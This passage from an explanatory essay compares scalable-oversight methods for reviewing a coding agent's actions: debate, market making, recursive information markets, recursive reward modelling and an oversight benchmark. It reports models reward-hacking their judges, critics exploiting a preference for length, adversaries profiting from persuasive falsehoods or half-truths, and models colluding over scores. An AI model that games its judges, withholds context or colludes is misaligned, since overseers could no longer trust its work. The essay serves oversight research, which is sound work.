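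Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed each case, a minority that started out right gave in to the majority more often than one that started out wrong. In more varied panels, the minority that started out wrong gave in more often, which is a reason to mix models if the company uses several to judge a debate.

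The choice of comparison matters in these experiments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat a single adviser on every task, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which the paper acknowledged made it easy to beat. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the adviser argue for its own answer. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its solutions to a weaker model. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution, and why.

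In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. Judges in these pairings accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the company could test both conditions with little effort on actions that engineers have already reviewed. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so one critique per action might be enough.

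None of these debaters had learned to exploit the judge through training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) made this possible by training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's judgements as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, its ratings kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever reward the solver lost, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

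Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when an automatic answer checker supplied the reward. The longer-lasting reliability with the critic matters more than the two extra points, because a company that can't measure its agent's true accuracy wouldn't know when to stop training. It needs a method that doesn't get worse if training continues.

The judge in this experiment resembles a forecaster that engineers never retrain, so a critic might also protect the company's forecaster from exploitation until new human verdicts arrive. But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain difficult points. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to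 fool it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even if they add little afterwards.

### Hubinger's market making

*AI safety via market making* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes another way to use arguments. A forecaster predicts what a person will believe at the end of the process. An adversary then produces the argument that moves the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The forecaster predicts again, taking the argument into account, and the two steps repeat until the forecast stops changing.

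Suppose the question is whether an engineer would approve the table deletion:

| Round | Forecast before | Adversary's argument | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | The tax program assembles the table's name as it runs | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | The company replaced that program last year | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | The schedule will still run the old program on 3 January | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | Nothing that changes the forecast | 0.05 |

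The engineer then reads all the arguments and puts the chance that the deletion is acceptable at 0.05. Training rewards the forecaster for how close its forecast was to 0.05 in each round, and the adversary for how much it changed the forecast each time.

Hubinger hopes the forecaster will eventually predict the whole exchange and start at 0.05. No argument would then move the forecast, so the company could discard the adversary and use the forecaster alone. He compares this to a market in which traders can influence the outcome. If the price is stable, it should already reflect everything they could do.

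The adversary must maximize only its reward for the current round. In the example, the three changes in the forecast add up to 1.95, while revealing everything at once would move the forecast from 0.90 to 0.05 and earn only 0.85. An adversary that maximized its total reward would therefore spread its argument over several rounds. Hubinger thinks engineers could check for this kind of planning more easily than for planning beyond the end of a debate.

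The most serious objection is that false arguments may be the most persuasive. Suppose that in the fourth round the adversary falsely claims that the tax program can use a backup copy of the table, and an engineer would need 40 hours to disprove this. If the engineer believes the claim and ends at 0.90, a well-trained forecaster will learn to begin at 0.90. The adversary could earn a reward in the next round by exposing the lie, but only if the engineer finds the correction more convincing than the lie. Hubinger accepts that market making shares this weakness with debate. He suggests letting the adversary question a saved copy of its earlier self and inspect its internal workings.

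Training may also never converge. Once the forecaster gives the final answer immediately, the adversary gets no reward. It could do better by varying its arguments at random, so that the forecaster can't predict which ones the engineer will read.

### A test with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of market making on 16 language models and five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense. One copy of a model gave a probability with its reasons, and a second copy argued to change that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended when the first copy had given ten probabilities or its last three were within 0.2 of each other.

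The final answers were more accurate than the first ones in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.1. Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 points, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama families gained between 0.7 and 5 points on average on four of the sets and lost about 1 point on the fifth. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate, although in some cases debate produced a larger improvement over the initial answers.

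Unlike Hubinger's setup, this one involved no person, so the first model reported its own belief instead of predicting a human's. Gho and colleagues also gave the models instructions but did not train them to forecast or to argue. The results therefore show that models often improve their answers after reading objections, but not that a forecaster can learn to predict what a person would finally conclude. Some of the improvement might have come simply from giving the model another chance to think. The stopping rule was also loose, since probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.62 would count as settled even though the answer had changed from no to yes.

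### Paying for information that buyers cannot assess

Rewarding whoever changes the reviewer's mind can encourage half-truths. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that fits the coding company. Suppose a reviewer thinks a deletion has a 10 percent chance of breaking something. A forecaster knows of a warning sign that would raise the reviewer's estimate to 40 percent, and of context that would then lower it to 20 percent.

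If the company pays for the improvement the reviewer expects in her quadratic score, the warning alone earns (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, and the warning with its context earns (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01. The forecaster therefore earns nine times as much by leaving out the context.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting further copies of the model add information, and valuing each contribution only after all the information is in. If the first copy gives only the warning, a second can supply the context and bring the reviewer to 20 percent. The first copy's contribution is then worth

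(0.1 − 0.2)² − (0.4 − 0.2)² = −0.03

and the second copy's is worth 0.04. The first copy would have done better to give the context as well and earn 0.01. At the equilibrium, the first copy provides information that no later copy can profitably correct, and the others add nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe this as a generalisation of market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts.

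They also show how it can fail. Suppose the best information is open to a misleading objection that takes few units to raise but 100 to answer. The first copy will withhold the information because it expects someone to raise the objection and nobody to spend the units to answer it.

Selling evidence to a reviewer is also difficult because she can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and once she has seen it she has no need to buy it. A language model can solve this by reading the evidence for her, deciding whether to buy it and forgetting whatever it doesn't buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let this model buy further information to help it decide, and keep that information for later decisions. They proved that a buyer should expect to do at least as well this way as under any other arrangement that uses only information it has paid for. The company could use such a market to pay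 forecasters for evidence that improves a reviewer's second verdict, while still scoring their forecasts against her first.

### Recursive reward modelling

A reward model learns from people's judgements of an AI system's work and forecasts how they would judge new work. Engineers use these forecasts as the reward when they train the system. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed repeating this process, with the systems trained at one stage helping people to judge harder work at the next.

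The coding company might use three stages:

1. Engineers train an assistant to list every program that uses a given table. They can check these lists themselves, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings.
2. Engineers use the assistant to review single deletions. A second reward model learns to predict these assisted verdicts, and the engineers use it to train assistants that judge deletions.
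3. Those assistants help engineers review a plan to reorganise the whole database, which involves hundreds of deletions. A third reward model learns to predict the verdicts on such plans.

The method could therefore both improve the rare reviews and supply the forecasts of them. But mistakes can pass from one stage to the next. Suppose each assisted verdict relies on ten answers from the assistants below, and one wrong answer is enough to make it wrong. If the first assistants are wrong 1 percent of the time and the errors are independent, verdicts at the second stage are wrong

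1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

or about 10 percent of the time. If the second-stage assistants reproduce those verdicts perfectly, verdicts at the third stage are wrong

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 percent of the time. The engineers can prevent this growth by catching mistakes. If they notice nine out of ten wrong answers at each stage, the error rate stays at about 1 percent throughout.

Random reviews will not reveal these errors if the reviewers use the same assistants. If the first assistant always overlooks the tax program, every later reward model can forecast the assisted verdicts perfectly and still approve the deletion. The company could detect this by having reviewers do some random reviews without the assistants, or with assistants from another developer.

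### Human time, weak judges and collusion

A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while a reviewer in market making has to reach the right conclusion from everything the adversary presents. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that this makes debate more efficient. In the dispute over a million invoices, the debate judge looks up a single invoice, but the market-making reviewer has no reason to trust the adversary's total for either half and would have to see every invoice. The adversary could shorten the review by citing the forecaster's predictions for smaller totals, but the reviewer would then be trusting forecasts that nobody may have checked.

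Recursive reward modelling needs human verdicts at every stage. If the company divides its 100 daily reviews equally among three stages, each stage has about 167 verdicts after five days. Even if reviewers find no serious failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the rate of serious failures at each stage, compared with 0.6 percent if all 500 reviews had gone to one stage.

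All three methods fail if the person making the final judgement makes systematic mistakes. A debate judge with a known weakness, such as a preference for long answers, rewards the debater that exploits it. In market making, the model predicts the person's final belief even if a falsehood caused it. In recursive reward modelling, people may be unable to check the assistants they depend on.

Debate gives the models the least reason to collude over their scores, because one model can gain only what the other loses. This doesn't deter collusion if both are copies of one model and share an aim outside the game. In market making, the rewards don't add up to zero. Suppose the forecaster's best estimate is that the engineer will end at 0.05, but it first reports 0.15. Under the logarithmic rule it loses about 0.05 on average, while the adversary gains 0.10 by moving the forecast back to 0.05. If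 one firm supplies both models and the company pays the same amount for each unit of reward either model earns, the firm profits from a false first forecast.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that any fixed number of models could also collude in their mechanism. They rely on the possibility that another model will join and expose the others. Recursive reward modelling has no built-in opponent, so assistants that favour the agent could mislead the reviewer unless the company adds critics.

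### The agent-score-difference benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) built a test for comparing oversight methods. They argue that judge accuracy, which earlier experiments measured, is the wrong metric. A judge who believes everything a model says will usually be right if the model is usually truthful, but will also believe its lies.

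They therefore run each method twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. If *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer in the first case and *p*₀ is the probability given to the false answer in the second, the agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₀

For example, a judge who believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6 gives a difference of 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a difference of zero.

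A small experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the agents. It used a version of the measure based on the quadratic score, for which the maximum is 2:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Two models debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| The judge answers alone, and the agent's score depends on agreeing | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one model's argument | 1.23 |
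| The judge questions one model | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate has a modest advantage over the judge alone, roughly equivalent to raising the probability of the true answer from 0.81 to 0.85. The low score for questioning one model is more striking, because the judge would have done much better by ignoring the model. An engineer who interviews the coding agent about its proposal may run a similar risk, though a person may be harder to mislead than GPT-4o-mini.

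The experiment did not include market making or recursive reward modelling, so it can't rank the three proposals. It also relied on models instructed to lie, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do so more skilfully. The scores are averages, which can look good even if a method occasionally rewards a disastrous lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future tests also report each method's worst results.
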